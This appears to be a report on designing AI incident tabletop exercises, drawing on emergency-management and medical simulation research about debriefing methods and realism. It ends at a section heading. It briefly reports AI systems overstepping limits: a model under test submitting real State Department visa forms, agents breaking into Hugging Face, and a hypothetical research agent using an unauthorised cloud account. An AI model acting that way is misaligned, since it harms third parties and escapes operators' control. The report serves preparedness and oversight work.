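# How to design AI incident tabletop exercises that change how organizations respond

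## What an AI incident exercise is and what counts as a changed response

An AI incident exercise is a rehearsal for responding when an AI system does something harmful or unplanned. The people who would handle a real incident work through an invented one and then discuss how it went. AI developers, companies that use AI models and governments all hold such exercises now. Most are tabletop exercises, facilitated discussions in which participants say what they would do as a scenario unfolds. Hospitals, fire services and cybersecurity teams used the method long before anyone applied it to AI.

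*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an event of the kind these exercises prepare for. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed it in October 2026. The company was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems, and Anthropic itself told the government about the episode. Although the harm was small, somebody had to notice the problem, decide whether to stop the tests, keep the logs and work out whom to call. Catching the May applications in time might have prevented the August ones.

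### The parts of a tabletop exercise

Planners set the objectives first, then write a scenario that requires participants to take the actions those objectives name. A useful objective names an action, the person who takes it and a time limit. For example, an observer can check whether the on-call engineer reached someone with the power to halt a test within 15 minutes of the first alert. An objective such as "improve coordination" is too vague to check.

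Participants get the scenario in pieces called injects. In a tabletop modeled on the visa episode, the first inject might be a log entry that shows traffic to a government website. The second might be a message from an engineer who thinks the practice server was down that night, and a later one might be a call from an official asking who keeps filing these forms. Planners note how they expect people to respond to each inject. They may also prepare an extra inject or two in case nobody takes the step the exercise is meant to test.

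A facilitator presents the injects and keeps the discussion on the objectives. Much of the skill lies in refusing vague answers. If someone says "we would notify the government", the facilitator asks who would, through which channel, and whether that person has the number. Observers stay out of the discussion and record the decisions, who made them, and where participants disagreed or did not know the answer. The facilitator usually promises at the start that nobody will be blamed for a wrong answer, because people who fear blame hide the gaps the exercise is meant to find.

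A debriefing follows the last inject. It is a structured conversation about what people did, why, and what to change. Emergency planners hold a first round immediately, while memories are fresh, and the facilitators and observers then compare notes among themselves. These discussions lead to an after-action report, which compares what the plan called for with what the participants did, examines the cause of each difference, and lists corrective actions. A corrective action is a specific fix with an owner and a deadline. In a well-run program, someone tracks each one until it is done, and a later exercise tests whether the fix works.

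### Saying it and doing it

A tabletop tests what people know and what their plans contain. It is a poor test of whether they could carry the plan out, because saying "we revoke the agent's credentials" takes a few seconds however long the real thing takes. In a functional drill, people carry out the response with real tools and channels, though there is no real emergency: the engineer revokes the credentials of a test agent while someone holds a stopwatch. If the only person with the necessary permission is on a plane, a drill will show it. A discussion may well not. (Emergency planners often reserve "drill" for a test of one function and call a test of several at once a functional exercise. For AI teams the difference matters little.)

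The largest format is the full-scale exercise. According to *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US disaster-response agency FEMA, people and resources deploy to a scene and act as if the incident were real, many activities happen at once, and the exercise needs more support than other types. An AI version might have a lab, its cloud host, a big customer and a government agency all respond in real time to the same simulated event.

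In situ simulation, a method from medicine, differs from other simulations in that it takes place where people normally work. The team on shift treats a mannequin in an ordinary ward bed, using whatever equipment is nearby. An AI lab could do something similar by sending a fake alert to its real on-call staff at three in the morning. Such simulations are good at exposing latent safety threats, which are faults in equipment, staffing or procedure that go unnoticed until an event or a simulation reveals them. An example would be an alert that still goes to an employee who has left.

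### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or acts outside the limits people set for it, and someone must respond. Most official definitions are narrower and differ on cases like the visa applications.

In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, proposes reserving "AI incident" for events that lead to harm, meaning injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms is an "AI hazard". Under these definitions, the visa applications were probably a hazard at most.

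*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" by conduct. In such an incident, AI agents, meaning models that can act through software tools, take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The visa episode fits this definition much better. It fits less well with the one CISA used for its first AI tabletop, which brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry. According to SecurityWeek, that exercise dealt with threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of the systems and information connected with it. A model that fills in a form on a website that is working properly might not qualify under that definition.

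California's threshold is far higher. The state's law on advanced AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), generally limits "critical safety incidents" to those involving death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Serious events can fall below the threshold. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach did not require a report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify EU authorities.

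The broad definition is more practical for designing exercises because responders have to act before a lawyer has classified the event. The classification is also worth rehearsing, since it determines which deadline applies.

### What a lab does and what a deployer does

A lab trains and tests advanced AI models. A deployer uses someone else's model in its own products or operations, such as a bank putting a customer-service agent on its website. When something goes wrong, the two see different things and have different ways to stop it.

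The lab holds the test logs and training records, and it can halt a model, change it, or withdraw it from every customer at once. NIST, NSA and CISA address their guidance mainly to such labs, though they note that it may also apply to deployers. They sort ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The "respond" stage includes both collecting evidence and shutting down the unwanted activity. These tasks can conflict, because an engineer who kills a process in a hurry may erase the record of why it misbehaved. European law involves a similar conflict. Under the EU's AI Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*, the provider of an AI system must assess the risk of a serious incident and correct the fault, but it must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

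A deployer will often see the harm first, because its own customers complain to it. It can switch the feature off, cut the agent's access to accounts and put staff back on the work. It usually cannot find out why the model behaved as it did, and for that it needs the lab. Draft EU guidance, as the law firm Freshfields summarizes it, gives a deployer 24 hours to inform the provider of a serious incident. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the provider's duties fall on the deployer, which is an awkward position for a company that cannot open up the model. One obvious inject for a deployer's exercise is therefore a contact at the lab who never picks up the phone. ("Provider" is also a slippery word here. A company that builds a product on a lab's model and sells it may itself be the provider in the law's sense.)

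Nobody has fully settled how to divide responsibility between labs and deployers. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still to be clarified. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the term US agencies now use for advanced AI.) Until then, each organization has to decide in advance who may pause a system, isolate it, notify outsiders or restore service (its decision rights), and how a warning sign reaches someone with the authority to act on it (its escalation path). If a lab and a deployer would each wait for the other to act, a tabletop can reveal the problem with little effort, provided both take part.

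### What success means

The usual scale for judging training comes from Donald Kirkpatrick, who introduced it in 1959. It has four levels.

| Level | What it asks | Example from an AI exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Did the participants value it? | The engineers liked the session and rated it highly |
| Learning | Do they know or can they do something new? | They can name the escalation path |
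| Behavior | Do they use it in real work? | In a real incident, they use that path |
| Results | Is the outcome better? | The incident does less harm |

An organization can measure the first two levels on the day of the exercise. It can measure the third, behavior, only in a real incident or something close to one. The fourth, results, is harder still to measure, because the harm an incident does depends on its severity and on luck as well as on the response. A changed response is therefore mainly a change in behavior, which matters because of its effect on results. It means that people respond better in a real incident than they would have without the exercise. For example, the warning reaches someone with authority sooner, or the logs survive the shutdown.

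Kirkpatrick's scale measures training, so it fits organizations imperfectly. An exercise can improve a response without teaching anyone much. Suppose a tabletop reveals that the night engineer lacks permission to stop an AI agent, and the company grants it the next morning. The next response will be faster even if that engineer never attended the exercise and everyone who did found it tedious.

Satisfaction scores cannot show that a response has changed, because they record how people felt about the session, and the thing that needs to change may be a permission setting or a phone list. The scores also tend to be high whatever happens. *Tabletop Exercises to Assess Prehospital Preparedness* (2025), the plan for a review of tabletops in emergency medicine, cites a study by Chou and colleagues in which 96.9 percent of students rated their own improvement in understanding at 4 or 5. Their scores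 on a knowledge test rose too, so they probably did learn something, but a rating that nearly everyone gives cannot identify which students would cope in a disaster.

Confidence can also rise for the wrong reason. The same review plan cites a non-randomized comparison in which tabletop participants reported slightly higher learning scores than participants in full-scale exercises. The reviewers suggest that the low-stress format allowed deeper understanding. That may be right, but people may also feel they have mastered a procedure when they haven't had to carry it out under the stress of a real incident. A team that leaves a tabletop sure of itself might then wait longer to escalate a real incident because it thinks it can handle the problem alone. The scores are still useful, since a session that everyone hated will be hard to repeat, but they don't measure whether the organization's response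 changed.

### Why the evidence comes from medicine

To learn whether exercises change real responses, researchers need many real emergencies, a record of how each one went, and some groups that rehearsed and some that didn't. Almost none of this exists for AI. Serious incidents are few and unlike one another, and the record is patchy. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

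Hospitals are in a much better position to judge whether training changes responses, because cardiac arrests, hemorrhages and difficult births recur all year and staff record times and outcomes as part of ordinary care. Researchers have also run controlled trials of simulation training for decades, comparing a group that trains with a similar group that does not.

The medical literature is weaker than its size suggests. Saleem and Khan (2023), in *Healthcare Simulation*, reviewed 39 articles and concluded that simulation is an effective way to learn. But they concede an "obvious lack of good quality supporting evidence" on outcomes and warn that learners may freeze when the simulated situation becomes real. Part of their case is that many institutions have adopted simulation, which is evidence of its popularity rather than its effectiveness. The trials they describe often measure nothing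 beyond learning, Kirkpatrick's second level. In one, by Keleekai and colleagues, nurses who had two hours of training in placing intravenous catheters improved in knowledge and skill compared with nurses still on the waiting list. That is good evidence of learning, but it doesn't show what the nurses did on the ward a month later. How well a medical finding applies to AI exercises therefore depends on which level the researchers measured. Because AI teams mostly talk, it also depends on whether people practiced with their hands or only talked.

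The question is which features of an exercise, and of what follows it, make an organization handle a later real incident better than it otherwise would have. This report begins with the rival views of how an exercise could change an organization, because they lead to different predictions. It then uses the medical research to test the choices a designer faces, starting with how to run the debriefing and how realistic to make the scenario. Next it takes up the harder questions of whether rehearsed skills appear in real emergencies, how fast they fade, and whether organizations repair the faults they find. Those answers are needed to judge how much carries over to AI incidents, to build one exercise for a lab and one for a deployer, and to work out how either could tell whether its exercise had worked.

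## Four views of how an exercise changes an organization

People who run or study exercises disagree about how an exercise could change what an organization does later. Emergency managers think an exercise works by exposing faults in the plan, which the organization then fixes. Researchers who study debriefing think it works by making people notice their own assumptions. A group of medical educators thinks neither is enough, because people get better at a task only by practicing it until they can do it properly. Some disaster scholars suspect that much preparation does little to improve the response and mainly makes everyone feel ready.

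Applying all four views to the same case makes them easier to compare. Suppose the executives of an AI lab spend two hours on a tabletop. In the scenario, one of the lab's research agents appears to be running jobs on a cloud account that nobody gave it. The evidence is unclear, and stopping the agent means stopping a training run that the company needs for a product launch. The executives agree that they would have paused everything within the hour and that the general counsel would have called the government. They debrief for ten minutes, and someone writes a report. Six months later, something similar happens for real. The four camps developed their ideas for hospitals, disasters and oil spills, so we can only infer what each would expect here, but the inferences differ a good deal.

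### Finding and fixing faults in the plan

FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) sets out the emergency managers' account step by step. Planners turn a vague ability into a target that names a task, a quantity and a time limit, such as containing chemical releases at a given number of sites within a given number of hours. If participants miss the target, evaluators trace each problem to the one that caused it until they reach the root cause. The organization then carries out corrective actions, so that responders to the next incident have a better plan, better equipment or clearer authority.

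How much an exercise changes an organization depends largely on how far back the evaluators trace the causes of a problem. Suppose the lab's executives can't say who may stop a training run because the name in the plan went out of date in the last reorganization, and nobody is responsible for updating the plan. If the company only corrects the name, it will probably have the same problem in a year.

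This account is attractive because it doesn't rely on anyone's memory. Brazil and Reedy (2024), in *Translational simulation revisited*, give an example from hospital wards, where injecting potassium too fast is dangerous. Training nurses about the danger may not prevent accidents until the hospital replaces the concentrated ampoules on the wards with bags of diluted potassium. Similarly, a doctor who knows exactly which blood products a trauma patient needs is not much help if the system for ordering and delivering them doesn't work.

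People who use in situ simulation came to this position partly by accident. According to *Translational simulation* (Brazil, 2017), early programs set out to teach staff and happened to find problems in the rooms and systems around them, and later programs looked for such problems deliberately. Brazil compares this use of simulation to diagnosis. When a hospital tests a new procedure this way, she writes, the participants are "variables held more or less constant", whereas training aims to change them. She also warns that a session meant both to improve technical skills and to test a hospital's communication systems is less likely to achieve either.

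Members of this camp disagree somewhat about tabletops. *The Role of High-Fidelity Team-Based Simulation in Acute Care Settings*, a systematic review, values in situ simulation because observers see care as it happens instead of hearing people speculate about what might happen. A tabletop consists almost entirely of such speculation. FEMA accepts tabletops as a way to examine plans before drills and larger exercises. *Preparedness Exercises 2.0* takes an approach from engineering that suits either format. Planners identify how a response could fail and can then build exercises around those failures.

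On this account, the AI executives' tabletop should find the faults that executives can discover through discussion. For example, two people may each believe they have the power to stop the run, or nobody may have it while the chief executive is on a flight. The session will not reveal that cutting off the agent's access takes 40 minutes, because nobody tries to do it. The two hours achieve nothing unless someone fixes the faults found. If someone does, the response six months later should be better, even if half the executives have left the company by then.

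The weakness is that an organization can complete a corrective action without fixing the problem. In FEMA's example of a good corrective action, a city holds a seminar for agencies that are confused about their roles in hazardous-materials incidents, with the planning finished within 90 days. The city could meet that deadline and its agencies could be as confused as before.

### Changing the assumptions behind people's actions

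Jenny Rudolph, a leading researcher on debriefing, says on the podcast The Sim Cafe that she wrote her dissertation on fixation error, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis and clings to it despite growing signs that it is wrong. She studied how anesthesiologists got stuck this way during surgical emergencies and how they got unstuck. A plan would not solve this problem, because a doctor who knows the emergency procedure by heart may still not use it if they don't recognize the emergency.

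Rudolph (2007) describes a chain from frames to actions to results. A frame is the picture of the situation that a person acts on, and it can include a diagnosis as well as a belief such as "It's not a good idea to discuss mistakes here". Other people can see the actions and most of the results, but they have to infer the frame. The debriefer therefore works backwards from a result that everyone saw to the action that led to it, and then asks what the person was thinking that made the action seem sensible. If the person comes away with a different frame, their later actions should change.

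Eppich, a physician who works with the same model, argues that changing only what a person does risks superficial learning. Eppich uses the case of someone who did not speak up while a patient was at risk. An instructor can tell that person to speak up in future, but the person may have assumed that the surgeon had already noticed, or that a junior's doubts would be unwelcome. These beliefs call for different conversations, and either will also cause trouble in situations that look nothing like the exercise.

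In this account, the exercise mostly supplies an event to talk about. *More Than 1 Way 2 Debrief* (Sawyer, Eppich and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to the educational theorist David Kolb and to the belief that people must reflect on experience to learn from it. In nursing, Kristina Dreifuerst based Debriefing for Meaningful Learning on similar ideas. Her method uses guided reflection and Socratic questions to develop students' clinical reasoning. Fegran, ten Ham‐Baloyi and colleagues (2022) reviewed 140 nursing studies in *Simulation debriefing as part of simulation for clinical teaching and learning* and found that researchers named her framework most often, though only 14 of the studies used it.

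Members of this camp think a debriefing needs more than friendly conversation. Rudolph, Simon and colleagues, in *There's No Such Thing as "Nonjudgmental" Debriefing*, want the instructor to state a critical judgment openly and then ask, with real curiosity, for the trainee's reasoning. *Debriefing with good judgment* (2007) rests partly on their own use of the approach in about 2,000 debriefings, where they found that it often led to self-reflection and changes in behavior. That finding is the judgment of the people who designed the method, but for a long time there was little other evidence. Fanning and Gaba, in *The Role of Debriefing in Simulation-Based Learning*, remark on how few papers explained how to debrief or how well the various methods worked.

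For AI incidents, the best argument for this view is that the next one probably won't look like the last. If all the executives assume that anything serious will reach them through the security team, correcting that team's phone list won't help with an incident that begins with a puzzled customer. An executive who has realized how much they rely on that assumption might take the customer more seriously.

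A debriefer from this camp would give little weight to the executives' agreement that they would have paused within the hour, and would ask why nobody proposed a pause for a stretch of the discussion. Maybe the head of research took the strange jobs for a billing error because the last three alerts had been billing errors. Maybe the chief executive thought asking for proof was responsible, while everyone else heard it as a no. A ten-minute debrief led by the chief executive is unlikely to uncover these reasons, so the later response should be about the same as it would have been without the exercise. With a shorter scenario and an hour of skilled debriefing, the camp would expect real change, but only in the people who were in the room, and the company would lose it as they left.

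### Practicing until the task is right

William McGaghie, Diane Wayne and Jeffrey Barsuk, medical educators at Northwestern University, are the best-known advocates of mastery learning, in which all learners practice for as long as they need to reach a fixed standard. Ordinary courses give everyone the same number of hours, and learners finish with different levels of skill. In mastery learning, instructors break a procedure into steps on a checklist and decide what score is good enough to be safe. They test each learner, coach the learner on the steps that went wrong, and test again. Learners must pass before they move on to patients. McGaghie, Wayne and Barsuk have worked extensively on inserting central lines, the catheters that doctors place in large veins, and Brazil cites that work as an example of training aimed at a specific result for patients.

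Elizabeth Hunt of Johns Hopkins University developed rapid-cycle deliberate practice for teams that resuscitate children. When someone makes a mistake, the instructor immediately stops the scenario, says what to change, and has the team go back a few seconds and try again. The team repeats the sequence until it gets it right, then continues. The method is partly a response to the usual format, in which a team performs badly once and then discusses its performance at length. Team members may come to understand their mistakes very well without ever having done the task correctly.

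Hunt's approach directly challenges the debriefing researchers. When a heart has stopped, everyone already knows the right action and only has to take it quickly. Asking why a doctor paused for 20 seconds may reveal something interesting, but Hunt would use the time for another attempt. The approach challenges tabletops on a more basic level, because a discussion only gives people practice in describing what they would do.

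Another advantage of a pass mark is that people can fail. In most tabletops they can't, because the group reaches a reasonable answer together and a member who had no idea what to do can just agree. That matters if this person is on call when an incident happens. Emergency managers also use this kind of practice. FEMA describes drills as a way to maintain skills, with immediate feedback and results measured against established standards. But emergency managers treat drills as one type of exercise among several, whereas mastery-learning researchers see the other types as at best preparation for this kind of practice.

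The approach needs a right answer, or at least a standard that people can agree on. It would work well for tasks such as revoking an agent's credentials or copying the logs before a shutdown. It would help only partly, if at all, with deciding whether unclear evidence justifies stopping an expensive training run. A lab could require someone to make that decision within 15 minutes and record the reasons, but no checklist can settle what the decision should be.

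A believer in mastery learning would expect very little from the executives' two hours, because they went through the scenario once, with no standard to meet and no second try. But a discussion resembles executives' real task much more than it resembles engineers', since much of what executives do in an incident is talk, as they weigh evidence, give instructions and make phone calls. In this exercise, however, the statement that "the general counsel would call the government" took the place of even that talking. It would count as practice if the counsel had to draft the notice in 20 minutes, hear what was wrong with it and draft another with the facts changed. That might make the counsel, though not the engineers, noticeably quicker six months later.

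### Reassuring everyone

The sociologist Lee Clarke went to Alaska in 1989, a few months after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. In *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, Clarke (1989) counts at least five spill response plans and looks closely at the one from Alyeska, the oil companies' pipeline consortium, which had promised to respond first. The plan was 248 pages long, and perhaps two-thirds of those pages were maps and equipment lists. State regulators had insisted on a scenario for a spill of 8.4 million gallons, and Alyeska supplied one about two pages long, noting that such a spill was highly unlikely. Its planners assumed calm seas, a light wind, flawless communications and perfect coordination among the agencies. In their scenario, booms, the floating barriers that contain oil, would be on site within five hours.

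The plan described a response that nobody could carry out. On the night of the spill, the barge that was supposed to carry the boom was empty, and reloading it took ten hours. Only 4,000 gallons of chemical dispersant were on hand, and an effective response would have needed nearly 500,000. By the third day the wind was blowing at 70 miles an hour. Clarke doubts that faster action would have made much difference, since the slick was probably too big for any equipment then available.

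He came to call such plans fantasy documents. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, a later comment for the University of Chicago Press, he explains that the planners took assumptions that held for small spills in fairly closed waters, where cleanup can succeed, and applied them to a huge spill. They expected to recover half the oil at sea, but Clarke says that no response on open water had ever recovered even 20 percent.

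In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke argues that such plans serve organizations and the public as symbols of control. In his account, an organization does something whose worst failure it can't really manage, while regulators, courts and neighbors want to know that it can. Its planners borrow methods from lesser emergencies, which makes an unknown look like an acceptable risk. Officials approve the plan, partly because they want to be reassured too. After some years without a disaster, people inside the organization believe it. When a Coast Guard vice-admiral heard about the Exxon Valdez, he said "That's impossible", because "we have the perfect system". By then, Alyeska had cut back the team whose only job was to deal with spills.

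This can happen without anyone lying. Clarke argues that simple greed at the oil companies doesn't adequately explain it, because the regulators had accepted the same plan. In *Mission Impossible?* (2006), Allan McConnell and Lynn Drennan describe a milder form of the problem. Planning for a crisis uses up resources for an event that may never happen. Organizations can also mistake having a plan for being prepared, and start to think of themselves as immune.

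Clarke mainly criticized plans on paper, and he partly sees exercises as a remedy. He contrasts Alaska with the nuclear industry and the airlines, where operators and pilots train in simulators. But an exercise can take over the assumptions of the plan it is supposed to test. Alyeska's plan for a big spill assumed calm seas and perfect communications, and a tabletop exercise with the same assumptions would have gone smoothly. *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness (or Pretending)*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a test for which operators had rehearsed in a simulator. Some of those operators were absent from the test two days later, and their replacements had not rehearsed. The rehearsals had not really tested the supervisors either, because when operators performed a step correctly, supervisors had no error to catch.

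Politics can also get in the way. *Transforming Crisis*, a Small Wars Journal case study of the US military exercise Unified Quest 06, warns that loyalties and competing agendas can compromise the criticism an exercise is meant to produce. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that many "lessons learned" reports exist to prove that someone in authority has done something about a disaster, and have little to do with its real causes. This challenges a central assumption of the emergency managers' account, that the report written after an exercise is honest.

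Guillén (2001), reviewing Clarke's book, complains that Clarke never quite decides how much harm the reassurance does. In some places fantasy documents seem to have no effect on how an organization works, and in others they make it less vigilant. Guillén suspects that the second is right but wants better support for it. Guillén also notes that Clarke never claims planning is useless, and that the book includes disasters that realistic planning made less severe. Clarke's argument is therefore best read as a warning about a common kind of preparation, and a designer has to work out whether a particular exercise belongs to that kind.

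The executives' tabletop shows some of the symptoms. It has an audience in the board, the regulators and large customers, who will all be glad to hear that it took place. The group reached a comfortable answer, and nobody got stuck. If the monitoring worked perfectly in the scenario, the cloud company picked up the phone at once, and the exercise led to no change that cost the company money, a skeptic would expect the company's response to be no better six months later. It might even be slower, because everyone believes the problem is under control.

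### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about emphasis, and a single program can borrow from several camps, using reflection to find both what to repair and what to practice. *Debriefing Gold* (Meshel, Dilos and colleagues, 2023) describes a program at a New York hospital that records what people say in debriefings. After a staff member who was sent for blood did not know where the blood bank was, the hospital made a map. When some weakness in the team leader's performance came up in more than 90 percent of a series of cardiac-arrest simulations, the staff built a course in which leaders practice those points.

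But two hours are only two hours, and a designer has to decide what to spend them on. The choice depends on five questions.

1. Does the debriefing method matter? Rudolph and her colleagues think the benefit depends on it. Emergency managers mainly need the debriefing to produce an accurate list of faults, and Hunt would break most of it up into short corrections during the exercise.

2. How realistic does an exercise need to be? People who use in situ simulation want the real room, staff and equipment. Mastery learning requires a faithful version of the task, though the room hardly matters. Clarke would care most about the assumptions, so that for him a discussion in which things go badly wrong could be more realistic than an elaborate drill in which they don't.

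3. Do rehearsed skills show up in real emergencies? Debriefing researchers and mastery-learning researchers both need this to be true, because they are trying to change people. Emergency managers need it less, since a repaired alarm works for staff who never rehearsed.

4. How often should an organization repeat an exercise? If the benefit is a skill, it will fade and people will have to practice again. If it is a repair, one further test may do until something changes. Repeating an easy exercise could simply add to the false confidence that worries Clarke.

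5. Does anyone fix what the exercise finds? The emergency managers' whole case rests on this. *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation*, a study across several hospitals, recommends giving frontline clinicians the authority and resources to act on the threats they find, and making institutions answerable for resolving them. For the AI lab, that means settling before the tabletop who can spend money on what it turns up.

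## Whether the debriefing method matters

The executives in the AI lab's tabletop spent ten minutes on their debriefing and let the chief executive run it. Medical research suggests fairly strongly that a proper debriefing would have helped them, but it is much less clear which method they should have used. The choice matters partly because a team can start using the simplest method the same day with a whiteboard, while the more ambitious ones need a debriefer with days of training.

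### Making it safe to admit a mistake

Every debriefing method depends on people saying what they really did and thought, and they are more likely to do so if they have psychological safety. Rudolph and colleagues define this as a person's sense that others won't ridicule them for trying something new, and that the group will treat a mistake as something to learn from together. A safe debriefing can still be uncomfortable, such as when an engineer hears that they left an agent running for 40 minutes too long.

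Before the scenario, the facilitator holds a pre-briefing to explain what the exercise is for, how it will run and where it will be unrealistic. In return, the participants agree to act as if the events were real, which simulation teachers call a fiction contract. Participants also need to know whether anyone is recording. *Debriefing Methodologies in Nursing Simulation* (Lomuscio, Capogna and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 54 nursing programs and 11 specialist simulation centers in Italy, which found that the centers were more careful than the programs about the limits of the simulation, the contract and the recording.

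At an AI lab, engineers will also want to know whether a manager can use the notes in a performance review, and whether the notes could end up with a regulator or in a lawsuit. The facilitator should find out the answers first, because if the legal department later breaks a promise of confidentiality, people will say very little in the next exercise. The facilitator also should not promise that nothing anyone does will have consequences. Rudolph and colleagues assume that participants mean well, but they move any concern serious enough for discipline to a separate conversation afterwards.

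Differences in rank make it harder for people to speak candidly. Rudolph and colleagues warn that their approach can fail with trainees whose culture expects them to defer to authority, sometimes even after careful preparation. *Culturally adapted meta-debriefing* (Armijo-Rivera, Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes how hierarchy and punishment for errors affect whether health workers in Chile speak up. A junior engineer who has to explain a missed alert in front of the chief executive is in much the same position, even at a technology company whose staff consider it informal.

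### Four ways to run a debriefing

The simplest method is plus-delta. The debriefer draws two columns on a board, one headed with a plus sign and the other with a delta, the Greek letter scientists use for change. Participants say what went well and what they would change, and the debriefer asks why. Fegran and colleagues include a third question, how to change it, which groups tend to skip. "Better communication" in the delta column is no use until someone says who will tell whom what. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, a similar checklist from the US health agency AHRQ, has the team's own leader recap the key events, ask the questions and set goals for improvement.

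Beginners can run plus-delta with little training. Its main weakness is that people can list only what they noticed. An engineer who never realized that the shutdown wiped the logs won't put it in the delta column, so an observer has to raise it. A study supports the advice to write the points on a board. Escribano Sánchez, Ruzafa-Martínez and colleagues (2021), in *Debriefing and Learning Strategies*, compared spoken and written plus-delta among 200 nursing students, without randomizing them. The students whose groups used the board reported slightly better learning strategies, by about half a point on a scale where the average was 56 and less than a point on another where it was 30. The study used a questionnaire about how they studied and didn't measure their nursing, but a board costs almost nothing.

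Rudolph and colleagues use advocacy-inquiry to uncover the frame behind someone's action. The debriefer describes something they saw, says what they thought of it, and asks how the other person saw it. The first two parts are the advocacy and the question is the inquiry.

Suppose that in a drill an engineer sees one of the lab's agents running jobs on an outside account at 2:10 a.m. The engineer investigates alone and pages nobody until 2:50. An angry debriefer might ask, "Why on earth did you sit on this for 40 minutes?" The engineer will defend themselves, and the debriefer will learn nothing. A kind debriefer might ask, "What does our policy say about escalation?" The engineer can tell that there is a right answer and that they are about to be in trouble for it. With advocacy-inquiry, the debriefer would say something like this:

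"You saw the jobs on the outside account at ten past two, and I didn't see you page the incident lead until ten to three. That worried me, because the agent could have been copying files all that time. How did it look to you?"

The debriefer's next step depends on the answer. If the engineer says, "I thought I had to be sure before I woke anyone," the frame is that a page is an accusation and needs proof. The debriefer can ask who else would have waited. If half the group would have, they might agree on words that make paging easier, such as "I can't tell whether this is real, and I want a second person to look." If the engineer assumed that the security team had received the same alert, someone should check whether it had. If the engineer didn't know there was an incident lead at night, the debriefer can tell them and move on.

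Asking about something a person failed to do is delicate. UI Health Care's *Possible Feedback on Debriefing from an Advocacy/Inquiry Perspective* (2024) recommends that debriefers state their own view first, then ask a short question, since a long one usually leads the listener to an answer. For example, when young doctors disclose an error to a patient without apologizing, the guide recommends opening with "I didn't hear you apologize" and advises against calling the apology a critical step that the doctor left out. The recommended wording allows for the possibility that the debriefer missed something.

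Rudolph's center adopted this approach after years in which its instructors hid their criticism behind gentle, leading questions. Trainees became confused or suspicious. The instructors also noticed that they were telling trainees mistakes were open for discussion and then avoiding the discussion.

In one of their sample debriefings, a team discussed a resuscitation that had become chaotic because nobody had said who was leading. The discussion revealed that a trainee called Diana had partly taken charge but kept quiet about it because she didn't want to seem bossy and wasn't sure she would do it well. Her colleagues said they would have been relieved if she had spoken up. A plus-delta session would probably have produced "clearer roles", and Diana might have kept quiet again the next time.

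Eppich and Cheng (2015), in *Promoting Excellence and Reflective Learning in Simulation (PEARLS)*, combine several techniques in a session with four phases:

1. Reactions. The debriefer asks how people are feeling and waits, so that more than one or two of them answer.
2. Description. Someone summarizes the main issues, without retelling everything, so that the group can see whether it agrees about what happened.
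3. Analysis. The group works through the parts that went well and the parts that didn't.
4. Summary. Each person names one or two things to take away.

The new part is a way of choosing a technique for each problem in the analysis phase. The debriefer asks whether the reason for the problem is already clear, how much time there is, and whether the problem concerns knowledge, technical skill or behavior such as teamwork. Applied to AI incidents, the choices might look like this:

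| Situation | Technique | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reason is clear, or time is very short | Say what to do next time, and why | An engineer used the wrong command to copy the logs |
| The group has not yet said what it noticed | Plus-delta | The debriefer opens the analysis of a shutdown drill |
| The reason is unclear and the problem is one of judgment or teamwork | Advocacy-inquiry | Nobody proposed pausing the training run |

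Eppich and Cheng also advise starting with topics that matter to both the participants and the instructor. They warn novices against lecturing too early. Their framework draws on published research, their own experience and two years of pilot testing. When they published it, they had encouraging comments from workshops but had not run a trial to see whether people learned more with it.

Debriefing for Meaningful Learning, Dreifuerst's method for nursing students, has six steps: engage, explore, explain, elaborate, evaluate and extend. *Using Debriefing for Meaningful Learning to Foster Development of Clinical Reasoning* (Dreifuerst, 2012) describes how the teacher first lets students release their emotions. The group then examines the decisions they made, the alternatives and the reasoning behind both. In the last step, students apply that reasoning to a situation they haven't faced. In an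 AI exercise, the debriefer might ask an engineer who paused a research agent whether they would have paused it if a hospital had been using it.

Dreifuerst, who invented the method, concedes in *Getting Started With Debriefing for Meaningful Learning* (2015) that its Socratic questioning can make it hard to learn. The method also conflicts somewhat with that of Rudolph, whose center gave up Socratic questions because instructors were using them to disguise criticism. The two methods may be compatible when the debriefer really doesn't know the answer, which will happen fairly often with AI incidents.

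All four methods were developed in teaching, but a lab also wants to find faults in its systems. *PEARLS for Systems Integration* adapts the same techniques to that purpose, on the view that systems-focused debriefing needs a different approach. When discussing the 40-minute delay, a teacher would ask what the engineer believed, while someone looking for faults would also ask whether the alert named a person to call and how many clicks it took to page that person.

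### How much debriefing helps

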